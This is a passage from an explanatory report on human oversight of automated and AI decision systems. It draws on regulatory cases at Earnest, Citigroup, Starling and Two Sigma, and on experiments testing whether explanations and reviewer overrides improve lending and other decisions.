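Earnest also had to give rejected applicants specific reasons. At one point it used a model to generate them, but the model sometimes produced none. An employee then had to work out why the lending model had declined the application, allegedly without any insight into its decision. Other employees, who declined applications by hand, chose reasons from a menu that at times left out educational inputs such as school rank. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. These employees could not give applicants an accurate explanation, and a wrong reason could also mislead any colleague who later used the records to check the model.

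Until June 2023, Earnest also allegedly refused, automatically, any applicant who did not have at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence. Anyone could understand that rule, so either the overseers did not know the law or nobody asked whether the rule complied with it.

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). The company must also set up an internal team to oversee its algorithms and test its lending models for discrimination every year. The settlement does not include an estimate of how much refused or overcharged applicants lost.

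### Warnings that took one click to dismiss

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. The order form accepted either a value in dollars or a number of units of a share index. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup, the trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion.

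The trader checked the size of the order in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true value of the order, but the trader did not check them. The example lender's software makes the same kind of mistake as the trading software when data on credit use is missing.

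A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard blocks, which traders cannot override, and these stopped $248 billion of the order. Most concerned soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once without reading them. The warning about the order's total value would have been the most useful, but it also depended on the missing price, so it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see it, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority.

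| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors the firm's own orders hands over to another desk because its staff are on leave |
| 08:54 | The trader begins entering the order |
| 08:56 | The trader dismisses the soft warnings, then clicks OK on a box showing a total of about $196 billion |
| 08:56:40 | Orders start to execute; within six seconds, 284 alerts about large orders reach the covering desk |
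| By about 09:02 | An index of European shares has fallen just over 4% from its previous close |
| 09:07 | The trader opens a separate risk system and sees a large, growing position in the wrong direction |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the covering desk about the incident |

The covering desk usually handled clients' orders. As share prices fell, its staff telephoned colleagues and read newswires to find out why, and answered clients' questions about the fall. The PRA points out that alerts on the desk's own monitoring system showed the large orders came from a single trader. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team received no reply to its email and followed up four hours later.

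Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. Automatic controls prevented far greater damage by blocking or suspending most of the order. The execution algorithm also spread the remaining sales over the day.

A trader who knew about the −1 would have had a reason to look at another field. But not knowing how the software worked cannot explain why the trader accepted a total of $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader had full power to cancel, and the correct information was on the screen.

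Lapses in attention are a better explanation, and Sterz and colleagues treat these as a problem of self-control. After a minor incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk had said that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Sterz and colleagues describe a related pattern, "learned carelessness", in which people check a reliable system less and less because nothing bad happens. Warnings that usually prove harmless could have a similar effect, although neither regulator found that the trader acted out of habit.

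### Weaknesses that people had already reported

Other people at Citigroup knew how to prevent an error of this kind. Its New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of an order since 2013. By 2022 the limit was $4 billion, low enough to have stopped the entire London order. In August 2020 internal auditors reported that nobody monitored whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks. The PRA wrote to firms that month about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. It also gave Citigroup repeated feedback about its controls.

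Citigroup fixed a large majority of the problems that its auditors and compliance staff identified, and kept the PRA informed of its progress. But it did not apply the block on total value in London until 13 May 2022, eleven days after the error. Staff had also weakened another control, which suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. They raised its threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed the threshold until after the incident.

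Starling had received a warning too. In a letter in March 2021, the FCA told the bank that it was screening customers only against listed people with known links to the UK, contrary to its own policy, and that it had given little reason for accepting the risk. The screening stayed restricted for another 23 months. Whoever read the letter knew the essential fact about what the system did, even if they did not know which setting caused it.

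Starling's managers also failed to carry out a September 2021 agreement not to open accounts for high-risk customers, and the bank went on to open 54,359 such accounts. A consultancy later found that senior managers disagreed about who was responsible for the restriction, and that nobody had told the engineers who had to change the software about it. Some of the information managers received was about how to reduce or remove the restriction instead of whether it was working. The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426 for this breach and its poor controls on financial crime.

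Two Sigma is the clearest case of people knowing about a weakness and failing to fix it. The firm kept the code for its live trading models in a secure file that only engineers could update. As the models grew, researchers began storing some numerical settings in a separate database, which they and other staff could edit without approval. According to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*, employees knew about the problem by March 2019. They warned senior management, but the firm took more than four years to address it.

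Between 2021 and 2023, one employee made dozens of unauthorised changes that affected 14 live models. He or his direct reports had developed all 14, according to *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint*, a summary by the law firm Carlton Fields. The changes cost some clients about $165 million and brought others more than $400 million in unintended gains, so an overseer who watched only the combined result would have seen a profit.

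Two Sigma's overseers may not have known which settings the models were using on a given day, but they could have found out without understanding how the models predicted prices. Every night, software could have compared the live settings with the last approved version. Removing staff's ability to edit the database would have been better.

Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, according to the SEC (2025). The settlement also covered a separate violation of the SEC's whistleblower protection rule. Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025) reports that the firm manages more than $60 billion, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain the delay. The employees who gave the warning lacked causal power, but the managers had both the knowledge and the power, so the managers' priorities are the most likely explanation.

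Sterz and colleagues warn that an overseer's duties can conflict with their other work. At Two Sigma, an employee could alter live models that he or his team had built. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have good intentions, but acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. A firm can limit the damage by requiring someone outside the team to approve each change.

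### Where the conditions were missing

The table applies the four conditions to the five firms. The regulators did not use these categories, so the judgements are interpretations of the published accounts. A dash means the accounts give no clear evidence of a problem.

| Firm | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | No guidance on when to disconnect the router | Old code on one server; effect of removing the new code | Staff attempted repairs while the system was trading | – |
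| Citigroup | No block on total order value in London | A missing price made the order look normal | Trader dismissed warnings; covering desk was busy with clients | – |
| Starling | Nobody clearly in charge of the account restriction | No count of alerts; engineers unaware of the restriction | – | Some reports focused on lifting the restriction |
| Two Sigma | Staff who gave warnings could not close the access | Unapproved changes to live settings | – | Managers delayed; one employee changed models without permission |
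| Earnest (alleged) | – | Reasons for refusals; effects on different groups | – | Underwriters discussed their own biases in internal messages |

Overseers in every row lacked some knowledge, but the gap was often small and specific, and a limit, a count or a test could have filled it. Only Earnest's employees clearly needed to know why a model had reached a particular decision in order to do their jobs.

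Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness for one person, but in a large firm each person may meet only some of the conditions. Citigroup's auditors knew that nobody monitored the overrides, but they did not run the trading desk. The covering desk had the alerts but did not connect them with the falling market. The trader could cancel the order but did not realise for 11 minutes that anything was wrong. At Knight, the people who received the 97 emails did not use them to diagnose the fault, even after the market opened. A firm can look for such gaps before a failure by checking, for each trigger, whether the person who receives the signal can interpret it and is allowed to stop the system without asking anyone else.

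## Do explanations help people notice a model's mistakes?

Reviewers who have to catch a model's mistakes need to know when it is wrong, and an explanation of each decision may only help them predict what it will do. Explanations may therefore not be the remedy they seem to be for the problem that Earnest's employees allegedly faced.

### Predicting an output and spotting an error

In the earlier example, an applicant's missing credit-use figure made her look safe to the lender. A reviewer who had memorised the scorecard could work out the model's answer and still approve her by mistake. A reviewer who knew nothing about the formula could find the error in a minute by asking her how much she owed on her cards.

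Researchers often test explanations by asking people to guess a model's output, a task called forward simulation. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, object that people rarely have to do this at work. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which neither success at forward simulation nor people's opinions of the explanations predicted how well the explanations helped them with a real task.

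*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured both abilities in the same people. In the first of its four experiments, 1,250 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Only some participants saw its formula, but all saw the same apartments and predictions. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

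People who saw the two-input model's formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the inputs of the eight-input model, even though following it more closely would have made them more accurate.

Seeing a model's formula made people worse at correcting its inflated price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000, but participants who could see this in the formula stayed closer to the prediction than those who could not. The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price against which to measure errors. But people who saw a formula also made larger errors than those who did not on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people with no model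 did better than either group. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, had similar results.

The researchers themselves could see from the formula that the model valued bathrooms highly whatever the number of bedrooms, so they knew what kind of apartment it would overprice. A validator at the example lender could use the scorecard in the same way to design test cases before launch. Knowing a system's logic may therefore help someone looking for weaknesses more than it helps a reviewer working through a queue.

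### Overriding more often and overriding better

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones from their willingness to override. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overrides. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of correct decisions that they override. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

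Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes about −1.64. The theory assumes that every case gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong the decision looks. These impressions follow one bell curve for correct decisions and another, of the same width, for wrong ones. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell right decisions from wrong ones.

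The example lender's reviewers catch 60% of errors and reverse 5% of correct decisions, so their d′ is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9. They override a decision when it looks more wrong than a threshold called the criterion. If they lower the threshold, they catch more errors and reverse more correct decisions, but d′ stays the same. The table shows what different reviewers would do with the lender's 500 borderline cases, of which 60 are wrong.

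| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct decisions reversed | d′ | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Selective | 46% | 2.3% | 1.9 | 28 | 10 | 42 |
| Current | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 36 | 22 | 46 |
| Eager | 80% | 14.5% | 1.9 | 48 | 64 | 76 |
| More able | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 48 | 22 | 34 |

The eager reviewer catches a third more errors than the current reviewers but leaves more wrong decisions than there would be without any review. The more able reviewer catches as many errors as the eager one but makes 70 overrides instead of 112. A manager who counted only overrides, or only caught errors, could easily reward the wrong person.

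The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formula:

β* = [Pr(correct) ÷ Pr(wrong)] × [(*V*₁ + *C*₁) ÷ (*V*₂ + *C*₂)]

*V*₁ is the value of leaving a correct decision alone and *C*₁ the cost of reversing one. *V*₂ is the value of catching an error and *C*₂ the cost of missing one. The reviewer should override only if what they see is at least β* times as likely when the decision is wrong as when it is correct.

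If all mistakes are equally serious, β* for the borderline cases is 440/60, or about 7.3. The lender's reviewers override at a ratio of about 3.7, so they override too readily. The selective reviewer in the table has the same ability but uses the best threshold. For all 10,000 daily decisions, of which 2% are wrong, β* is 49. Reviewers who checked every decision at that threshold would catch only about 14% of errors, but would leave 186 wrong decisions instead of 570.

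Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, can be understood as a threshold for intervening that is too high for the stakes. Undue distrust, which researchers often call algorithm aversion, is a threshold that is too low. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical can correct automation bias but cause undue distrust. An explanation that helps people notice mistakes should raise d′, the measure of how well they distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones.

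Agreement rates alone cannot show whether this has happened. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, points out that a person who agrees with correct advice may have reached the same answer alone. Some newer studies therefore record the person's decision before and after the advice. They count how often people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first kept their answer despite wrong advice.

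### Professionals who knew that a model discriminated

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a model they knew to be discriminatory. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany.

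Another 528 people had already played applicants. In the lending version, each received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to return to the lender. The researchers trained two models to predict who would return the most. The model they called fair used age, education, income and an interview score. The one they called generic also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and Germans.

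Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had behaved. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed the weight the model gave each characteristic and the grade it gave each applicant on that characteristic. These overseers therefore knew the model's inputs and the direction of their effects, which is more than many loan reviewers know.

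The professionals followed both models equally often, but not very often. Even when a model's overall grades for two applicants differed by two points, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model's recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

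The recommendations still affected who was successful. Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic model, participants discriminated against women, and Italians were also disadvantaged. A model's bias can therefore affect people's decisions even when they ignore much of its advice.

The researchers had told participants what was wrong with the model, so ignorance can't explain this result. Incentives may partly explain it. In the lending version, the generic model was about 92% accurate and the fair one about 85%, so participants had no financial reason to prefer the fair one. In later interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Everyone who had a model also saw explanations, so the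 experiment does not show whether the explanations helped. It suggests, however, that disclosing a model's bias is not enough to make people correct it.

*Preference for Explainable AI* describes an experiment in which explanations changed decisions. Participants acted as loan officers and decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a US lender, using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most profit. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these seemed purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden. If a lender pays reviewers by loan performance and makes explanations optional, the reviewers may not open them.

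Experiments on hiring have also had mixed results. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people picked three of five candidates after seeing simulated AI recommendations. Their choices reflected the AI's racial bias. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, found that recruiters working with AI produced lists that were fairer to women and men than the lists recruiters or AI produced alone. These recruiters did best when they reviewed the AI's recommendations before searching for more candidates themselves. They could add people the AI had missed, whereas the Commission's participants could only choose between two applicants.

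### Explanations that make faulty logic look sound

The FCA has tested explanations of credit decisions on a much larger group, though with members of the public instead of staff. In *Credit where credit is due* (2025), Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five decisions about invented applicants, and paid them for correct answers. Two decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals.

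In one wrongful refusal, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, the algorithm refused someone who earned £180,000 and used 11% of their available credit, because it based the decision only on their debt collection accounts. In the third, it did not factor in an income of £280,000. The researchers used their own simplified model of missed payments to define which decisions were correct.

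The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants. The second listed only the inputs the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision. The table leaves out the second explanation, whose results on the two errors of logic fell between those of the first and the third.

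| Decision | Correct judgements: all available data | Combined explanation | Combined explanation with exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Refusal based on one input alone | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant input | 51% | 36% | 31% |

Participants who saw the exact rule were 18 to 20 percentage points less likely to challenge faulty logic than those who saw only the available data. Pooled over the five decisions, d′, a measure of how well participants told faulty logic from sound logic, was roughly 1.9 with the rule and 2.3 with only the data. Greater trust in the algorithm cannot explain the whole difference. If participants had only raised their threshold for challenging a decision, their false-alarm rate would have fallen from about 5% to about 2%,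 but it did not change.

Yet when people saw the rule, the share who thought they had enough information rose from 62% to 78%, and the share who felt confident about challenging a wrong decision rose from 72% to 76%. They were also 18 points better at naming the most important input. A lender that chose between explanations using a quiz or a satisfaction survey would probably have picked the one that made people worst at finding errors.

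Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether it makes sense. The applicant with £180,000 did have debt collection accounts, so the algorithm had applied its rule correctly. They also suggest that additional information makes a simple error harder to spot. The experiment did not test these ideas separately, so neither is proven. The list of all available data may also have helped people notice the error, because it drew attention to incomes that the algorithm had ignored. But that cannot explain the effect of the rule, because adding the rule to an otherwise identical explanation reduced detection by 12 points in one case and 5 in the other.

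People can also find a wrong answer more convincing when it comes with an argument. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared raters who had different kinds of AI help with raters who had none. When the AI was wrong, showing its evidence, reasoning and judgement together cut the odds of a correct rating by about 54%. A rater with a 60% chance of being right unaided would have about a 41% chance with this help. When the help left out the AI's judgement, raters did not do significantly worse than without help. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

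Longer explanations written by language models have not solved the problem. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants received a model's recommendations while predicting people's incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. Adding a language model's analysis of the recommendations, either all at once or in steps, did not significantly change how accurate participants were or how much they relied on the recommendations.

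Older research had already cast doubt on human review in general. Gaube and colleagues cite Green and Chen's (2019) experiments on loan and pretrial decisions as evidence that oversight can introduce its own errors and bias. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment in which letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations made them more willing to use it and more confident, but less accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled many such experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. That average includes many tasks at which the AI was better, so it does not rule out useful oversight where reviewers have information that the model lacks.

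### Fraud analysts and a change of design

Experiments with professionals can also mislead if the task is unrealistic. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), three experienced fraud analysts reviewed online purchases that were hard for a retailer's fraud model to classify. The researchers concluded that explanations made the analysts more accurate.

Amarasinghe and colleagues brought back the same three analysts and made the test more like their job. Half the purchases in the earlier sample were fraudulent, whereas the real rate among such purchases was 15%. The earlier study also weighted every error equally, so approving a $2,000 fraud counted the same as blocking a legitimate $20 purchase. The new study measured the share of possible revenue lost to the analysts' mistakes, including future business from customers they wrongly turned away. It also let analysts pass doubtful cases to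 a senior colleague.

The analysts reviewed 500 purchases under each of seven conditions. In five of them, they saw the purchase data alone, the data with the model's score, or the data and score with an explanation from one of three methods. The other two conditions used random or irrelevant explanations to test whether an explanation's content mattered. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the real explanations helped the analysts more than the score alone did.

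The study had only three analysts from one setting, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. But it compared explanations with the score alone, which is a more informative design than that of many studies that report success. In one such study, which Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise, anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in blood oxygen better with a model and its explanations than with neither, but the prediction alone might have produced the whole improvement.

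Explanations may be more useful when they expose a contradiction that the reviewer can act on. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which contradictions within an algorithm's rationale helped loan evaluators disagree with the algorithm at the right time.

### What helps people catch errors

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into two groups. Some encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves, and others help them understand the system and how reliable it is. The later apartment experiments tested one remedy from each group.

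In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated the price of every apartment before they learned about the model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the model's formula were as good at correcting its large mistakes as people who did not. Judging first may have made them look at each apartment carefully. But the researchers did not randomly assign people within one experiment to judge before or after seeing the predictions, so other differences between the experiments could have contributed.

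The fourth experiment provides better evidence because its 800 participants were randomly assigned to see a warning or not. When an apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, those in the warning group were told that the combination was unusual and asked to take it into account. They deviated more from the model's inflated prediction than participants who saw no warning. Among those who saw the warning, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

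The example lender could use the same idea by telling reviewers, "Credit use is missing, and the score treats it as 0." Reviewers would then know about a weakness and when it applies, which a list of important inputs wouldn't show them. But someone who knows the system's logic has to find the weakness first.

Training reviewers on a model's typical errors is also promising, but its success depends on the kind of errors. Bansal and colleagues found in 2019 that people more easily learned where a model fails when its failures followed a simple, consistent pattern. Errors caused by a broken feed from one bank follow such a pattern, but the scattered errors of a boosted model may not.

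Experience alone may teach reviewers little. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The same article mentions British child welfare experts who did correct wrong advice. A lender's reviewers could get clearer feedback from the weekly practice batches of old applications.

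Prompts that make people stop and check can help, but their wording matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts on people reviewing an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. People accepted errors least often when the prompt made them consider the AI's assumptions, and most often when it contained "what if" questions. The difference was small, and no other pair of prompts differed significantly.

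Showing people an AI's assumptions does not always improve their accuracy either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new screen listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed.

A model can also help by being less confident when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses signal detection theory to show that a less accurate model can lead to better decisions if its stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. The example lender's reviewers check 200 decisions, which contain about 20 errors. They correct 12 and introduce 9 new ones, leaving 97 errors in total. Another model makes 120 errors, but 90 of them are among its 200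 least confident decisions. The reviewers check those 200, correct 54 errors and introduce about 6, leaving 72.

A model's stated confidence could do harm if it is uninformative, because people respond to it. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants judging loan applications relied on the AI much more when its stated confidence was high.

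The example lender could combine several of these methods. A reviewer would first see the application and documents and record a provisional decision, then see the score together with any warning about missing or unusual data. An extra two minutes on each of the 500 borderline cases would add about 17 hours of staff time a day.

### How far the findings apply to trained staff

Online participants often know little about the work they are asked to judge. In the loan experiment on AI confidence, they rated their familiarity with loan applications at an average of 1.8 out of 5, and with AI-assisted approval at 1.3. An experienced credit officer would probably notice sooner that it is odd to refuse someone with an income of £280,000.

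Research on software suggests that overseers do better when they know the subject. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code, some of it with hidden defects. Participants who rated themselves more proficient in the programming language Python tended to oversee the agents better, but those with more experience of AI agents did not resolve more defects. If the same is true of lending, a firm should choose reviewers who understand credit over those who are used to working with AI. However, the study was small and relied on people's own ratings of their skill.

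Other differences suggest that staff could do worse than the FCA's participants. Three of the five decisions in the experiment were wrong, compared with 12% of the example lender's borderline cases, and the image-labelling research found that people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Participants also judged only five cases, while a reviewer may handle dozens in a day under pressure to finish. But a reviewer can phone an applicant or ask for a bank statement, which participants could not do.

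The detection rates from these experiments therefore poorly predict those at any particular firm. The gap between understanding a model and noticing its mistakes deserves more weight, because researchers found it in two very different tasks, pricing apartments and making credit decisions. The evidence from professionals is more limited. The Commission's experiment had bankers play a game instead of making lending decisions, and the fraud study, though its work was realistic, had only three participants. In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) designed an experiment with loan underwriters that adapts the AI's signals to each person's past decisions, since the same display may not suit everyone.

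A lender can run its own test by adding old applications that the model is known to have decided wrongly to the normal queue and randomly showing explanations for half of them. It should also include correct decisions, to check whether explanations help reviewers spot errors or just make them more suspicious of every decision. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of wrong decisions caught, the example lender would need about 350 wrong decisions with explanations and 350 without. It would need more if reviewers differed widely in ability.

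Results for individual reviewers are much less certain. The formula gives an infinite d′ for a reviewer who catches all 10 planted errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a standard correction that adds half an error to the number caught and one to the total, which gives a hit rate of 95%. Even with this correction, 10 cases are too few for a manager to rank reviewers.

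## Do human overrides improve lending decisions?

Unlike researchers who plant errors in an experiment, a lender doesn't know which decisions are wrong, so it has to judge its reviewers' overrides by whether borrowers repay. Field studies have found that human judgement improved lending decisions in some cases and worsened them in others. The result seems to depend largely on what staff knew and what their employers rewarded.

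### Suppliers who could adjust a credit limit

Suppliers often act as lenders by letting customers pay later for goods. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 such lenders that bought credit scores from Credit2B. Its neural network estimated how likely each customer was to pay on time, and its software recommended a credit limit. The researchers randomly gave about half the lenders a slider for adjusting the limit to reflect their "expertise and private information". Employees at the other lenders could still depart from the recommendation, but their employers often restricted this, so the experiment compares more discretion with less.

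Lenders with the slider moved further from the recommended limits without lending more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores. Over the next two months, their portfolios had a 13% larger reduction in late payments than the other lenders' portfolios. Their customers' average score from a separate credit agency also rose two to three points more on a 100-point scale.

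Almost all of this improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts. Discretion made no measurable difference for public companies or for private companies that used social media. Discretion made late payment worse among customers that many lenders competed for. But lenders with the slider also had a 68% larger increase in sales orders, so some may have knowingly accepted slow payers to win business.

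Two months is too short to show how many of these customers eventually failed to pay, and the main measure counted a payment as late even if it arrived within 30 days after the due date. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Still, random assignment makes it unlikely that the lenders with the slider were already better at lending.

### Car loans decided by people or by software

A large US car lender ran a different test in which people and software each decided alone. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships. The lender randomly sent each application to software or to its underwriters, the staff who decide whether and on what terms to lend. The software used a formula like the example lender's scorecard, with weights from a regression. The underwriters considered similar facts, such as credit score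 and income, but followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, each with one interest rate.

The applications led to about 140,000 loans. The software's loans earned about 29.1% of the amount lent, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans, and were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default. Jansen and colleagues had to estimate the final profit on loans that were still running, but the software's advantage was nearly as large among some 19,000 loans whose original terms had ended. The underwriters did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones. The underwriters' borrowers paid 0.44 percentage points less interest on average.

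These underwriters made lending decisions in place of the software, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have improved the software's decisions by checking them. The experiment also took place in ordinary economic conditions.

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examines how automated lending decisions performed when conditions changed, using 179,968 car loans that the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen made between 2018 and 2022. Both companies automated more decisions above certain credit score cutoffs, such as 720 at Nissan. Borrowers just above and just below a cutoff are otherwise similar, so Khoei used the jump in automation there to estimate its effect. Before the pandemic, automated and human-underwritten loans defaulted at similar rates. Afterwards, automated loans became 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years.

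That figure is doubtful, since only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Passing the cut-off changed the underwriting method for only about 8% of borrowers. The calculation attributes the whole change in defaults to them, which magnifies the effect of anything else that differed at the cut-off. The direction of the result is more believable than its size. Underwriters responded to the pandemic with smaller loans and shorter terms, and Khoei suggests they could anticipate layoffs and discount credit scores that payment holidays had inflated. The automated loans also carried higher interest rates, which may have caused some of the defaults.

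### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

When a reviewer approves someone the model would have refused, the lender eventually sees whether that person repays. It can't check a reviewer's decision to refuse someone the model would have approved, because refused applicants leave no repayment records.

Suppose two of the example lender's reviewers each make 100 overrides. A repaid loan earns £400 and a default loses £4,600. The table includes results the lender could calculate only if it knew whether refused applicants would have repaid.

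| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved against the model | 50 | 50 |
| Defaults among them (recorded) | 3 | 5 |
| Recorded effect on profit | +£5,000 | −£5,000 |
| Applicants refused against the model | 50 | 50 |
| Would have defaulted (unknown) | 2 | 8 |
| Unknown effect on profit | −£10,000 | +£20,000 |
| True effect on profit | −£5,000 | +£15,000 |

A manager who looked only at repayment records would praise A and retrain B, although A costs the lender money and B is valuable. The reviewers can't learn from the records either. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan mathematically study a similar problem, in which a person supervises a machine's repeated decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* explains their conclusion that the setting can prevent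 the supervisor from finding out whether the machine decides better. A person may therefore keep overruling a good model without having an irrational dislike of algorithms.

Even the recorded outcomes are easy to misread. Costello and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Puri, Rocholl and Steffen in which loans approved through discretion performed no differently from other loans. If a model would have refused those borrowers as too risky, the loan officers did well to find ones who repaid as often as everybody else, so the result doesn't show that discretion was useless. A 2013 study by Degryse and colleagues found more direct evidence that discretion helped predict defaults beyond what public information could.

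Researchers and lenders have several ways round the missing outcomes:

- **Random assignment of applications.** A refused applicant brings the lender no profit whether or not they would have repaid. If the lender lets the model decide a random half of applications and lets reviewers override it on the rest, it can compare total profit per application without knowing what refused applicants would have done.
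- **Random assignment of discretion.** Costello and colleagues compared whole portfolios, so they didn't need to judge individual refusals.
- **Strict and lenient reviewers.** Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 random applications. One approves 600 people, of whom 30 default, and the other approves 700, of whom 42 default. If the lenient reviewer approved everyone the strict one would have, the extra 100 borrowers defaulted at a rate of 12%, which is too high to be profitable.
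- **Cut-offs.** Khoei's method works without an experiment, but only for borrowers near the cut-off.
- **Deliberate lending.** A lender can approve a small random share of the people it would normally refuse and see how many repay.

### Loan officers with the last word

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match to the usual arrangement, in which a person sees a recommendation and makes the final decision. At a Chinese lender to small businesses, an AI uses over 20,000 variables to propose a loan amount, interest rate and term. The lender randomly assigns each application to a loan officer, who interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and can change or reject the proposal.

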